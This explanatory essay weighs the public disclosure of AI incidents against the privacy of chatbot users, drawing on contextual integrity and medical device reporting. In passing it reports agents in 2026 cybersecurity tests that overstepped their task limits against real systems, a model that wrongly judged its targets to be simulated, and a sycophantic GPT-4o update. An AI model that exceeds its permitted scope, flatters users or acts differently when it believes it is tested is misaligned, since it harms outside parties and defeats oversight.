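# User privacy and the public disclosure of AI safety incidents

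## Why explaining an AI failure can expose a user

AI incident reporting is the practice of collecting information about events in which AI systems cause harm, so that companies, regulators and the public can learn from them or hold someone responsible. Other industries have done this for decades. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation, has received more than two million reports since 1975, as Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The practice is still new for AI, and it is difficult with chatbots because the best record of what went wrong is usually a private conversation, which may describe an illness, a debt or a marriage. Publishing the conversation can expose the user, but withholding it may hide a fault that will hurt other users.

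### Incidents and the records they leave

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human or other legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the OECD's definition of an incident as the basis for a shared reporting form. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found this split throughout the field, and found that statutes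 add narrower terms of their own.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or helps to cause, harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are valuable mainly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The user in a near miss was not harmed and may not know that anything went wrong, but publishing the record of the conversation would reveal just as much about them as if they had ended up in hospital.

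The provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or offers it to users, usually holds that record. The record can be the transcript, which is the text the user and the system wrote to each other, or the log, which adds the model version, the settings, any tools the system used and any safety flags it raised. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also includes the model's "reasoning traces", the working text that some models produce on the way to an answer. A user can often save a copy of the transcript but normally can't get the rest of the log, so an outside investigator who wants it has to go to the provider.

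### Four ways a conversation leaves the provider

Reporting an incident means telling an authority, usually in confidence, while public disclosure means telling everyone, though people often say "disclose" for both. Wei and Heim separate submitting a report from what the recipient does afterwards, which may include sharing the information with other bodies, publishing it, ordering an audit or taking action against the company. A regulator could therefore hold a full transcript for years without any of it becoming public.

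When a lawsuit or prosecution calls for the record, the law compels the provider to give it to the court. The record is released to settle the dispute, and the parties read it. Whether anyone else learns about the AI failure depends on how much of the material enters the public file.

Referral is a provider's decision to notify police or another authority about a user without being asked by that authority. The transcript is then used as evidence about the user, who may seem about to hurt somebody, rather than about the system, as in an incident report. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of the referral policies of large American AI companies, describes how the company takes text the user wrote to get a response from the model and runs it through an automated system, which looks for risks and policy violations and flags the conversation.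 A person can consistently favour confidential incident reports and oppose referrals, or the reverse, because the two have quite different consequences for the user.

### Why a chatbot is unlike a brake

When a car's brake fails, an engineer can remove the part and examine it. If the cause is a worn seal, the engineer can publish that finding in full without naming the driver. The driver's conduct, such as speed or skipped servicing, can also matter, so the contrast with a chatbot is one of degree. But such facts seldom reveal much about who the driver is.

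If a chatbot writes "you can stop taking it", the advice may be good for someone who has finished a short course of tablets but dangerous for someone whose medicine needs to be reduced gradually. An investigator can judge the output only by reading it alongside what the user wrote. The investigator also needs the user's words to tell whether the model overlooked a warning sign in the message or never received one. Ezell and colleagues list an unclear request among the possible causes of an incident, along with defects in training and design, and they consider the complete inputs to the model necessary for reconstructing what happened.

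Reconstruction is also harder because AI safety failures are probabilistic, as Wei and Heim point out. The same question may get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next, so an investigator who gets a sensible reply to a roughly similar question has learned very little about the reported failure.

The text that explains a failure is often the text the user would least like to see published. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which ranked them above email and below text messages. Even so, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their personal finances and about 27% their mental health. The sample came from an online panel and leaned towards men, Democrats and people with degrees, so the exact percentages may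 not hold for users in general. The broader finding that people share personal information in conversations they consider sensitive is harder to dismiss, and they have reason to worry. In August 2025, as Tran and colleagues recount, researchers discovered that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by accident, which included passport numbers, medical records and employment histories.

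### Whose privacy is at stake

The user wrote the text and is usually also its subject. But people also write about their families, colleagues and friends, and *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* counts those people as subjects of the conversation in their own right. Conversations that mention them are probably common, since about a fifth of the respondents in the survey by Tran and colleagues had discussed personal relationships with ChatGPT. A woman might write about the drinking of her husband, who never opened an account or accepted any terms of service. Deleting her name may not protect him, and it may not protect her either, because anyone who recognises him can work out who she is.

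Some users have died, in some cases after the events that an investigator wants to explain, and families have already sued providers over such deaths. A dead user can't consent to publication or object to it. Relatives may want the transcript published as a warning to others or kept private, and they may disagree among themselves. They may also appear in the transcript, which gives them a privacy interest of their own.

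### Contextual integrity

One familiar way of thinking about privacy sorts information into private and public. On that view a user who has told a company about an illness has already given the secret away, and it hardly matters who hears it next. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed an alternative called contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, applied it to the surveillance of people in public places, where the private/public distinction gives little help. A later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Secrecy is no part of the definition. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of the setting it belongs to, and stating those norms fully takes five items:

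- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle": consent, confidence, a legal requirement, a judge's warrant and so on.

Changing one item can turn a proper flow of information into a violation. A congregant can properly confess to a priest in confidence, but the priest breaks the norm by repeating the confession to a third party, even though the words and the subject are the same. Court records are a less obvious example. A court file is "public" both on paper in a courthouse and on the internet, but Nissenbaum argues that comparing the five items before and after the move online can challenge the claim that nothing has changed. A stranger on another continent can now read the file without traveling.

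A conversation about symptoms works the same way. The user describes them to the chatbot to get an answer. If the provider reports the conversation to a safety authority, the information goes to a new recipient under different conditions. If the provider publishes it, anyone can read it, and no reader is bound by a duty of confidence. A reason for reporting the conversation is therefore not enough to justify publishing it.

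Nissenbaum's framework allows new flows of information. She starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, then asks who gains and who loses from the change, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. In medicine, this can justify disclosure against the patient's wishes. Doctors may pass information to public health officials, who combine many cases to locate a toxic chemical or contain a disease. This is probably the closest precedent for AI incident reporting, but it is limited because the information goes to officials who need it for their work, and Nissenbaum names the press among those who should not get it. Disclosure can also undermine the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers others as well as themselves. By analogy,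 chatbot users who expected publication might leave out a symptom that would have changed the answer, though this is conjecture.

The theory fits chatbots imperfectly because it relies on settled norms, and it is far from settled whether asking a chatbot about a medicine is more like visiting a doctor or searching the web. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of twelve disabled people who use AI assistants, describes a recipient that "is two parties at once" and remembers. The participants still had consistent expectations and wanted a disclosure to travel no further than it should.

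The survey by Tran and colleagues is more troubling for the theory. Each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody obtained their ChatGPT conversations, with the recipient, purpose, topic and safeguards varied at random. Consent, anonymization and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings, but only slightly. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about four points compared with asking for consent in advance, and the average rating was low, at 37.6. The recipient had no detectable effect, and ratings were no higher for a hospital than for an insurance company or a government agency. But no scenario described an investigation after somebody had come to harm, so it would be premature to conclude that restricting a transcript to a few officials would do little to reassure users.

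### The conflict as an argument

The conflict between explanation and privacy can take the form of four premises:

1. Preventing repeats requires knowing what happened.
2. Knowing what happened requires the conversation.
3. The conversation identifies its author.
4. Nobody should expose a person without good reason.

Even if all four hold, it doesn't follow that preventing a repeat requires exposing a user to the public, so whether prevention justifies exposure is not the only question left. A few people can learn what happened on behalf of everyone else. For example, an investigator can read the transcript under a duty of confidence and find out what went wrong without the user's neighbours learning anything. The argument for public disclosure needs a further claim, that the public must see the evidence too.

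Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and that there is not yet an adequate way to turn a confidential analysis into public accountability. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 AI privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, found that AI developers and users reported too few of them. The cases came from a public, crowdsourced repository, so failures that nobody made public are missing. If companies will not volunteer their failures, and only companies and officials see the evidence, the public has to take a good deal on trust. This is a reason to tell the public something about a failure, but whether that must include the user's own words is a separate question.

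The least contested premise is that preventing AI failures depends on knowledge about them, and the OECD's reporting framework is based on it. But a provider can sometimes stop a failure by withdrawing a feature it does not understand, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk.

Evidence can test the middle two claims most directly, and both are matters of degree. An explanation might need three messages or three months of them, and a summary might serve as well as the original. Medicine and cybersecurity offer a comparison because both have long had to explain failures that involve other people's private data. Deleting a name is easy but may not prevent identification. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from records that had been processed to protect it. How often such attacks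 would succeed against a chatbot transcript is an empirical question. The rule against exposing people without good reason is a moral premise that no experiment could refute, but evidence about consent, court orders and restricted access can show what good reasons look like in practice and how often anyone needs one.

An invented case can test these claims. A nurse in her thirties has twins and lives in a town of 12,000 people. She asks a chatbot about a medicine her doctor has prescribed, stops taking it on the chatbot's advice, and ends up in hospital. The transcript includes her age, her job, the twins and the town.

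## How much of a conversation an explanation needs

Whether someone needs the conversation to know what happened depends on what they want the explanation for. An investigator who wants to know why the chatbot told the nurse to stop taking her medicine may not need to know that she has twins. A statistician studying how often this happens may not need her conversation at all.

The people who design incident reports haven't settled how much of a conversation an explanation needs, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. A report could supply enough detail for a causal analysis, merely flag an event that deserves investigation, or help reveal a pattern across many events, and each aim calls for different information. The template Sidhu and colleagues propose has no field for a transcript. The reporter gives the model's name and version, the dates, the kind of harm and the number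 of people affected, and describes in their own words what the system did.

### Five purposes

Incident counts can be published without any user text, but they are hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that reports of a harm can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have started to pay attention. To tell these causes apart, analysts also need a measure of exposure and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. The paper's best case is self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven, so analysts can calculate a rate per mile. For a chatbot, the equivalent of miles might be conversations or weekly users. The provider has both figures, and neither reveals anything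 about an individual. But a person or program still has to read the nurse's conversation once to classify it.

**Finding the cause** can require all of the conversation or none of it, depending on where the fault lies. If the fault entered during training, the company's own records may be enough. If the model mishandled one person's messages, the evidence is in the exchange. An investigator can't know at first which of these happened, and so should start with the full conversation. Suppose the nurse mentioned on Monday that her doctor had put her on a long course of treatment, and asked on Thursday whether she could stop. An excerpt from Thursday makes the bad advice look like a reasonable guess, while the full transcript shows that the model already had the information it needed. The published finding can be a paraphrase, such as "the model failed to use what the user had said earlier about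 the length of treatment", which a developer can act on and which doesn't identify her.

**Reproducing the failure** requires the most detail from the conversation. A model generates its reply from all the text it is given, so a paraphrase may produce a different reply. Whoever reruns the conversation needs the exact wording, the earlier turns, the model version, the settings and anything the system had stored about the user.

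**Assigning responsibility** also requires the full transcript, though only a few people have to read it. Excerpts are risky because each side picks its own. The provider can quote a warning the chatbot gave on the first day, and the nurse's lawyer can quote the line where it told her to stop. Whoever decides between them needs both passages, everything between them, and some assurance that nobody has altered the record.

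**Warning the public** usually doesn't require quoting the user. People need to know which product was at fault and when, what kind of advice it gave, and what to do now ("ask a pharmacist before you stop taking this"). The exception is when the company denies the fault, because a short excerpt is stronger evidence than a paraphrase. Publishing only the chatbot's half of the exchange may not protect the user, because chatbots often repeat what users tell them. A reply that opens with "As a nurse with young twins" reveals as much as the user's question did.

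For three of the five purposes, then, somebody has to hold the full record. None of them requires everyone to have it.

### Evidence to keep and information to disclose

The most detailed proposal for what that record should contain comes from computer security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or an email account. An attacker might, for example, hide instructions in a document that the agent will read. Two lead authors combined the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on what an investigator would need after such an attack.

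Investigators want every message between the user and the agent, all the working text the model produced while reasoning, all the data it read or changed, and each tool call with the exact request and response. They also want the identity under which the agent acted, since an agent may borrow a user's permissions or have its own. For memory and outside data, a version number is enough if the material is fixed, but investigators need a complete copy of anything the agent can rewrite. They need this much detail because agents fail over a sequence of steps, and the text that misled an agent may exist only briefly before or during the failure.

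An AI agent's log can reveal far more than a chat transcript. An agent that sorts somebody's email, for example, has read messages from people who never dealt with the AI provider.

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company must log to reconstruct an incident from the information it discloses in a report. They do this for security as well as privacy. If a report exposed everything in the log, an attacker could break into a system just to force its operator to reveal secrets. Publishing only totals reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If a published table shows six incidents of a rare type, a company that filed five of them, perhaps falsely, knows that the sixth belongs to a competitor and can work out some of its details.

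Public release, reproduction and court cases may need different levels of detail. Standard reports would avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to contain a fair number of incidents, possibly with statistical privacy tools as well. For the nurse, "health advice, adult, hospital admission" might cover hundreds of people, while "nurse, thirties, mother of twins" might cover only one. But an engineer who reads "health advice" can't tell whether the model recommended the wrong dose or stopping the medication abruptly, and those may be different faults.

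All this is expert judgement. Nobody in the study tested whether investigators with the complete record find more causes than those with a shorter one, and the study does not settle which evidence a report should disclose. The list also rests on the assumption that an attacker may try to cover their tracks, so it is probably longer than a case of bad medical advice requires. Even so, a requirement to record a conversation does not require anyone to publish it, and opponents of either requirement should say which one they oppose.

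### Explanations published without a user's conversation

Companies have published several substantial explanations that include no private user's conversation. These show how much a company can explain without one, and which claims outsiders have to take the company's word for.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it far too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. Engineers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's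 release process had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the test scores were good and a small trial group seemed to like it.

OpenAI's longer account explains the failure without quoting any user. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. It worked without transcripts because the failure affected many people at once and its cause lay inside the company. Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could observe the behaviour, and other developers could learn from what the account said about ratings. But outsiders could not check the causal explanation, because OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave each signal or the results of the tests that had looked good. OpenAI described its conclusions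 as an early assessment. It also said that stored memories of a user had made the flattery worse in some cases, which a general account of training only partly explains.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group. These aggregate figures identify no one, and they give outsiders a sense of scale that no collection of transcripts could.

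OpenAI's estimates are also very hard to verify. Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania. If the detection system catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it adds about 700 false alarms, and an uncorrected estimate is about twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it gave no error rates and did not explain whether or how its estimates correct for errors.

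Access to the text would help the public judge whether a model responded well, but less than one might expect. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Since specialists disagree this often after reading the responses, publishing the text won't settle the question. The public would probably learn more if clinicians whom OpenAI had not chosen graded a confidential sample.

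The fullest explanations so far concern incidents that involved no private user. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside systems or people during cybersecurity tests. Test designers had written the instructions, so the explanations could be published without exposing a user's private information.

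On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents. It judged them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models' working text repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after researchers showed fresh copies of one of the models the outputs it had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. A reader with only the July summary could hardly have caught the mistake, because the evidence against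 it was in the transcripts.

The September assessment came with one complete transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of that incident line by line. For the other incidents, Anthropic agreed to give wide access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch that its first search had missed. Even with full access to the transcripts, the models and the training data, Anthropic found no single root cause.

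UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a single test. In 10 of them, agents went beyond what the testers had intended. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound. Investigators had to read the inputs, as they would a user's messages, to determine how far the instructions or the model were at fault. The institute stated what it did not yet know, including how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

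Two investigations of this incident then appeared on the same day in October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Outsiders can at least compare them. Anthropic counts nine runs out of 43 in which its model overstepped, which fits the institute's total of ten, because the tenth involved an OpenAI model. Both investigators have a stake in the findings, since Anthropic built the model and the institute deliberately switched on internet access for the test. But their interests differ, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a second statement from the same company. Nobody could publish the nurse's conversation as Anthropic published its test transcript, but a second organisation could read it in confidence and publish its own conclusions.

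### Replaying a failure with invented prompts

An investigator who can't publish a conversation may be able to publish an imitation of it. In the nurse's case, the investigator could invent a bus driver in his fifties in a large city who has the same prescription and asks the same question. The investigator then gives the imitation to the same version of the model, with the same settings, a few hundred times and counts how often the model advises the driver to stop.

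Because the model's replies vary, a company may have to ask the same question many times to see a fault. If a dangerous answer comes up once in 100 replies, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent runs is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is 82% after 20 runs, so a company that tries a question 20 times and sees nothing wrong has very little evidence that the fault is absent. The chance falls to 37% after 100 runs and about 5% after 300. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 replies, reaching 5% takes about 3,000 runs.

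Replays can also show which personal details an explanation needs. The investigator changes one detail at a time and checks whether the failure rate changes. The nurse's town almost certainly makes no difference, so the report can omit it. Her job might matter if the model gives blunter advice to people who appear to be professionals. Having twins might also matter if she is breastfeeding. When an identifying detail turns out to be part of the cause, accuracy conflicts with privacy, but only over the details that the test shows are relevant.

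Imitation works best for short exchanges. In a 2026 post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". An invented prompt tends to make the sign obvious, and a model that handles an obvious sign well may still miss it amid three months of small talk. Developers can invent long conversations too. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI described a set of them, modelled on real situations and chosen because they were likely to cause failures, on which its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. But developers learn what to put in such conversations from real cases.

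One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the position of a message can greatly affect what a model does. Researchers took the real transcript of a test incident and inserted a reminder that the agent must stay within the limits of its task, which they could do only because Anthropic had the original. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed. An agent in a hacking test is very different from a chatbot that advises a patient, so the percentages won't be the same. Still, an excerpt that includes all the relevant messages but leaves out what came between them could make a model look safer than it was.

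Stored memory causes a different problem, because it may not appear in the conversation. Many chatbots save notes about a user and feed them into later chats. Suppose the system noted in March that the nurse dislikes taking medicine, and this note skewed its answer in June. An investigator who replays the June conversation on a new account gets sensible advice and may conclude that the nurse misread the original answer. This is a good reason to log what was in memory at the time, as Pustozerova and colleagues recommend for agents.

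Models may also recognise an imitation and respond to it as one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the UK institute's test in a simulated setting. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Because they really were simulated in the rerun, it is hard to know what the same behaviour would mean outside it. The paper still advises evaluators to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, though good behaviour there is less reassuring. A chatbot might likewise answer an obviously invented patient more carefully than a real one, though this is a guess.

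Invented prompts probably work best alongside the original conversation. An investigator with confidential access runs both, confirms that the model fails about as often on the imitation as on the original, and publishes the imitation with both failure rates. Outsiders can then rerun the imitation for as long as the provider keeps that version of the model available. This keeps the nurse's words private, but someone must still have a copy of them to make the comparison.

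### Keeping the record long enough

A provider can't show an investigator a conversation it has deleted, and privacy law generally favors deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than they need it. These limits make sense because thieves can steal stored conversations, employees can misuse them, and courts can order a company to preserve them. Nearly all stored conversations belong to people who will never be part of an incident.

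Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings in enough detail to trace what led to an incident. They also recommend collecting and keeping as little identifiable data as possible. They acknowledge that these principles conflict and leave each organisation to balance them. This is difficult because nobody knows in advance which conversations an investigation will need.

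Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime, and those logs to be retained for at least six months. "High-risk" broadly means AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about tablets doesn't automatically belong to either group, so the requirements may not cover the nurse's conversation. Amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

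Pustozerova and colleagues raise two objections to the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. The Act does not specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or the delegation of tasks, so a company could keep its logs for six months and still lack the entry that explains the failure. Six months may also run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has introduced gradually. The same applies to harm that builds up without an attacker. If the system saved its note about the nurse in March and gave her the bad advice in June, and she complained in November, the March log would be eight months old.

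Evidence from self-driving cars suggests that such delays are common. In the data Abraham and colleagues used, which came from a public database of media reports, incidents surfaced an average of 170 days after they happened. That is almost six months, so many must have taken longer than that. The comparison is imperfect because a car company usually learns of a crash at once, even if the media report it much later. A chatbot provider may hear nothing until the user complains, and the user may take months to connect an illness with a conversation.

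Keeping every conversation for years would solve this but reduce everyone's privacy. A narrower option is to delete conversations on schedule but freeze a record as soon as a user complains or an automated monitor flags it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitors alone are therefore not enough, and an easy way for users to request a freeze matters about as much as a good detector.

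Providers can also keep different parts of the log for different periods. The model version, the settings and the history of changes to safety filters contain almost no information about any user, so a company could store them for years with little risk to privacy. If a user had saved the transcript, it could be combined with these records to replay many short exchanges. This would not recover a deleted memory note or the model's working text, and it would not help users who never saved a copy.

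## How medical device reporting separates the event from the patient

Regulators of medical devices have dealt for decades with records that describe both a product's failure and a patient's illness. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million device reports a year, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The reports describe deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in which a device may have played a part. The FDA deletes what would identify the patient and puts the rest in a public database, and no one has to ask the patient's permission first.

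### One report, from the hospital to the database

On 18 January 2019 a hospital patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses software to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The result was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the case from the FDA's public files in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

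The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), 21 CFR Part 803, sets out who must report such a case and when. A hospital has ten work days to report a serious injury after its medical staff learn that a device may have caused or contributed to it. The report goes to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the hospital doesn't know who made the device. Deaths must be reported to both. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five work days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The 30-day limit was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would probably cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, so the system includes many near misses.

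The threshold for reporting is low. A device can "contribute" to an injury through user error, so a company can't skip the report merely by blaming the user. It doesn't have to report if someone qualified to judge, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device played no part. Filing a report isn't an admission of fault, and the company can still deny that its product did any harm.

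The sender files the report on Form 3500A, giving the patient's age or date of birth, sex, weight, and a "patient name or other identifier", which can be a code. Under the FDA's disclosure rules (eCFR, *Personnel, medical, and similar files*), senders should delete patients' names before submitting a record to the agency. If the FDA needs a name, it requests it separately. The record is pseudonymized, because the hospital can still match the code to the patient.

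The report then has a free-text section, where the sender describes what happened, how the device was involved, what treatment followed, the relevant test results and any conditions the patient already had. This section contains much of the information that makes the report useful and much of what the patient might not want strangers to read.

The manufacturer must investigate every event it reports, try to obtain whatever the hospital left out, and explain any remaining gaps. HeartFlow found that one of its analysts had made a mistake and that the software had not failed. A manufacturer must keep its file on an event for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. That is at least four times the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. FDA staff may read and copy the file, which may refer to a patient's medical records instead of duplicating them.

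The FDA publishes its version in the MAUDE database. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the agency replaces trade secrets with "(b)(4)" and private personal or medical details with "(b)(6)", named after an exemption in freedom of information law, so "(b)(6)" might appear in place of a date of birth. Age, sex, weight, race and ethnicity normally stay, as does the redacted narrative. The FDA withholds the name of a hospital that reports, but shows the state and occupation of the person who first raised the problem. In the HeartFlow case, anyone can learn that the analysis missed something, that the patient needed urgent care and that an analyst was at fault, without learning who the patient was.

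Someone who knows that a neighbour had a particular operation in a particular month might recognise an entry in these files with the right age, weight and state, and then read the rest. Some researchers therefore go too far when they treat the files as containing no patient information. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that doctors inject to shield the rectum during radiotherapy, gives this as the reason for seeking neither consent nor ethics approval.

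Serial numbers are a harder case because they help investigate the device but can also identify the patient. Only one patient carries the implant with a given number, so the FDA deletes it. The lot number can stay, and it is usually enough to find a bad batch. RAPS reported that Madris Tomes, who owns a commercial tool for analysing device reports, has called on the FDA to stop redacting the device identifier. The database now has a field for the part of the identifier that gives the device model, but serial numbers are still withheld. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a serial number is a personal detail that changed the chatbot's answer, and there is no equivalent of a lot number to publish instead.

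### Why nobody has to ask the patient

US health privacy law normally requires a hospital to get a patient's written authorization before disclosing medical information for purposes unrelated to treatment, payment or running the hospital. 45 CFR 164.512(b) makes an exception for reporting to public health authorities. *Public Health*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), confirms that hospitals may disclose patient information without authorization to authorities legally empowered to receive it.

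The same rule also lets a hospital send patient information to a private company responsible for an FDA-regulated product, if the purpose concerns the product's quality, safety or effectiveness, according to the eCFR. HHS gives the reporting of adverse events and product defects as examples. The hospital doesn't have to be convinced that the product was to blame, and most early warnings would go unreported if it did. But it may disclose only the minimum it reasonably needs to.

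This exception only permits disclosure, while Part 803 requires reporting. Two further rules, 21 CFR 803.9 and 20.63, protect against wider exposure by requiring the FDA to delete identifying details before it publishes anything. Neither the FDA nor a manufacturer may reveal the identity of the patient or of a voluntary reporter in response to a request, demand or order. The exceptions are narrow. Patients can get their own reports, without other people's names. A court can order disclosure in a malpractice case between the patient and the reporter. The patient and the reporter can also both agree to disclosure in writing, though neither the FDA nor the manufacturer has to ask them. The FDA added these protections in *Protecting the Identities of Reporters of Adverse Events and Patients* (1995) and overrode state laws that would have required disclosure of the names.

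In Nissenbaum's terms, the patient's information reaches new recipients under a legal duty instead of consent, and each recipient gets less of it than the last. The patient can't block these disclosures, but the public doesn't learn the patient's name.

The FDA's device tracking rules, by contrast, require companies to be able to find the people who carry certain devices, for instance if one turns out to be dangerous. Companies need names and addresses to do this, but under eCFR's *Confidentiality* the patient may refuse to release them. So US device law gives patients a choice when the regulator needs their identity, but not when it mainly needs information about the event. An AI incident rule could make the same distinction.

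### What the FDA changed in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for all the products it regulates. The FDA planned to move device reports into it and retire MAUDE by the end of May, and to publish reports in real time. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), noted that the duty to report had not changed, although some of the codes on the electronic form had. The firm expected AEMS to offer device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers ten years.

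The switch may have taken longer than planned for devices. In mid-July, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still relied on MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. Device reports remained public in some form, since the latest update on openFDA, the agency's open data service, was dated 20 October.

The change that matters most for privacy may be AI-based redaction, which Morgan Lewis lists among the new system's tools. Software can process millions of narratives far faster than people can, but real-time publication leaves less time to notice a name the software missed. The FDA said it would meet its obligation not to release identifiable patient information, but its announcement did not include an error rate for the redaction.

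### The EU publishes less

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, relies on similar reports but handles public disclosure differently. Under Article 87 as adopted, a manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident to a national authority, ten days if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days if it poses a serious threat to public health. Member states must encourage doctors and patients to report incidents too, but the Regulation itself does not require them to.

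Article 88 has no close counterpart in Part 803. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious, if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Under Article 89, the manufacturer investigates a serious incident and the authority assesses the findings. If the product needs correcting, the manufacturer sends users a "field safety notice" that explains the fault and what to do about it. Article 90 covers monitoring the data for patterns, and Article 91 covers the standard forms.

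Article 92 provides for an electronic system to handle this information, part of a European database called EUDAMED. National authorities and the European Commission can see the reports. Doctors and the public are to have "appropriate levels of access", which leaves open how much of an individual report anyone outside government will see. The Regulation makes field safety notices public, so a European patient can find out that a pump has a fault and what to do about it, but may not be able to read the reports that revealed the fault.

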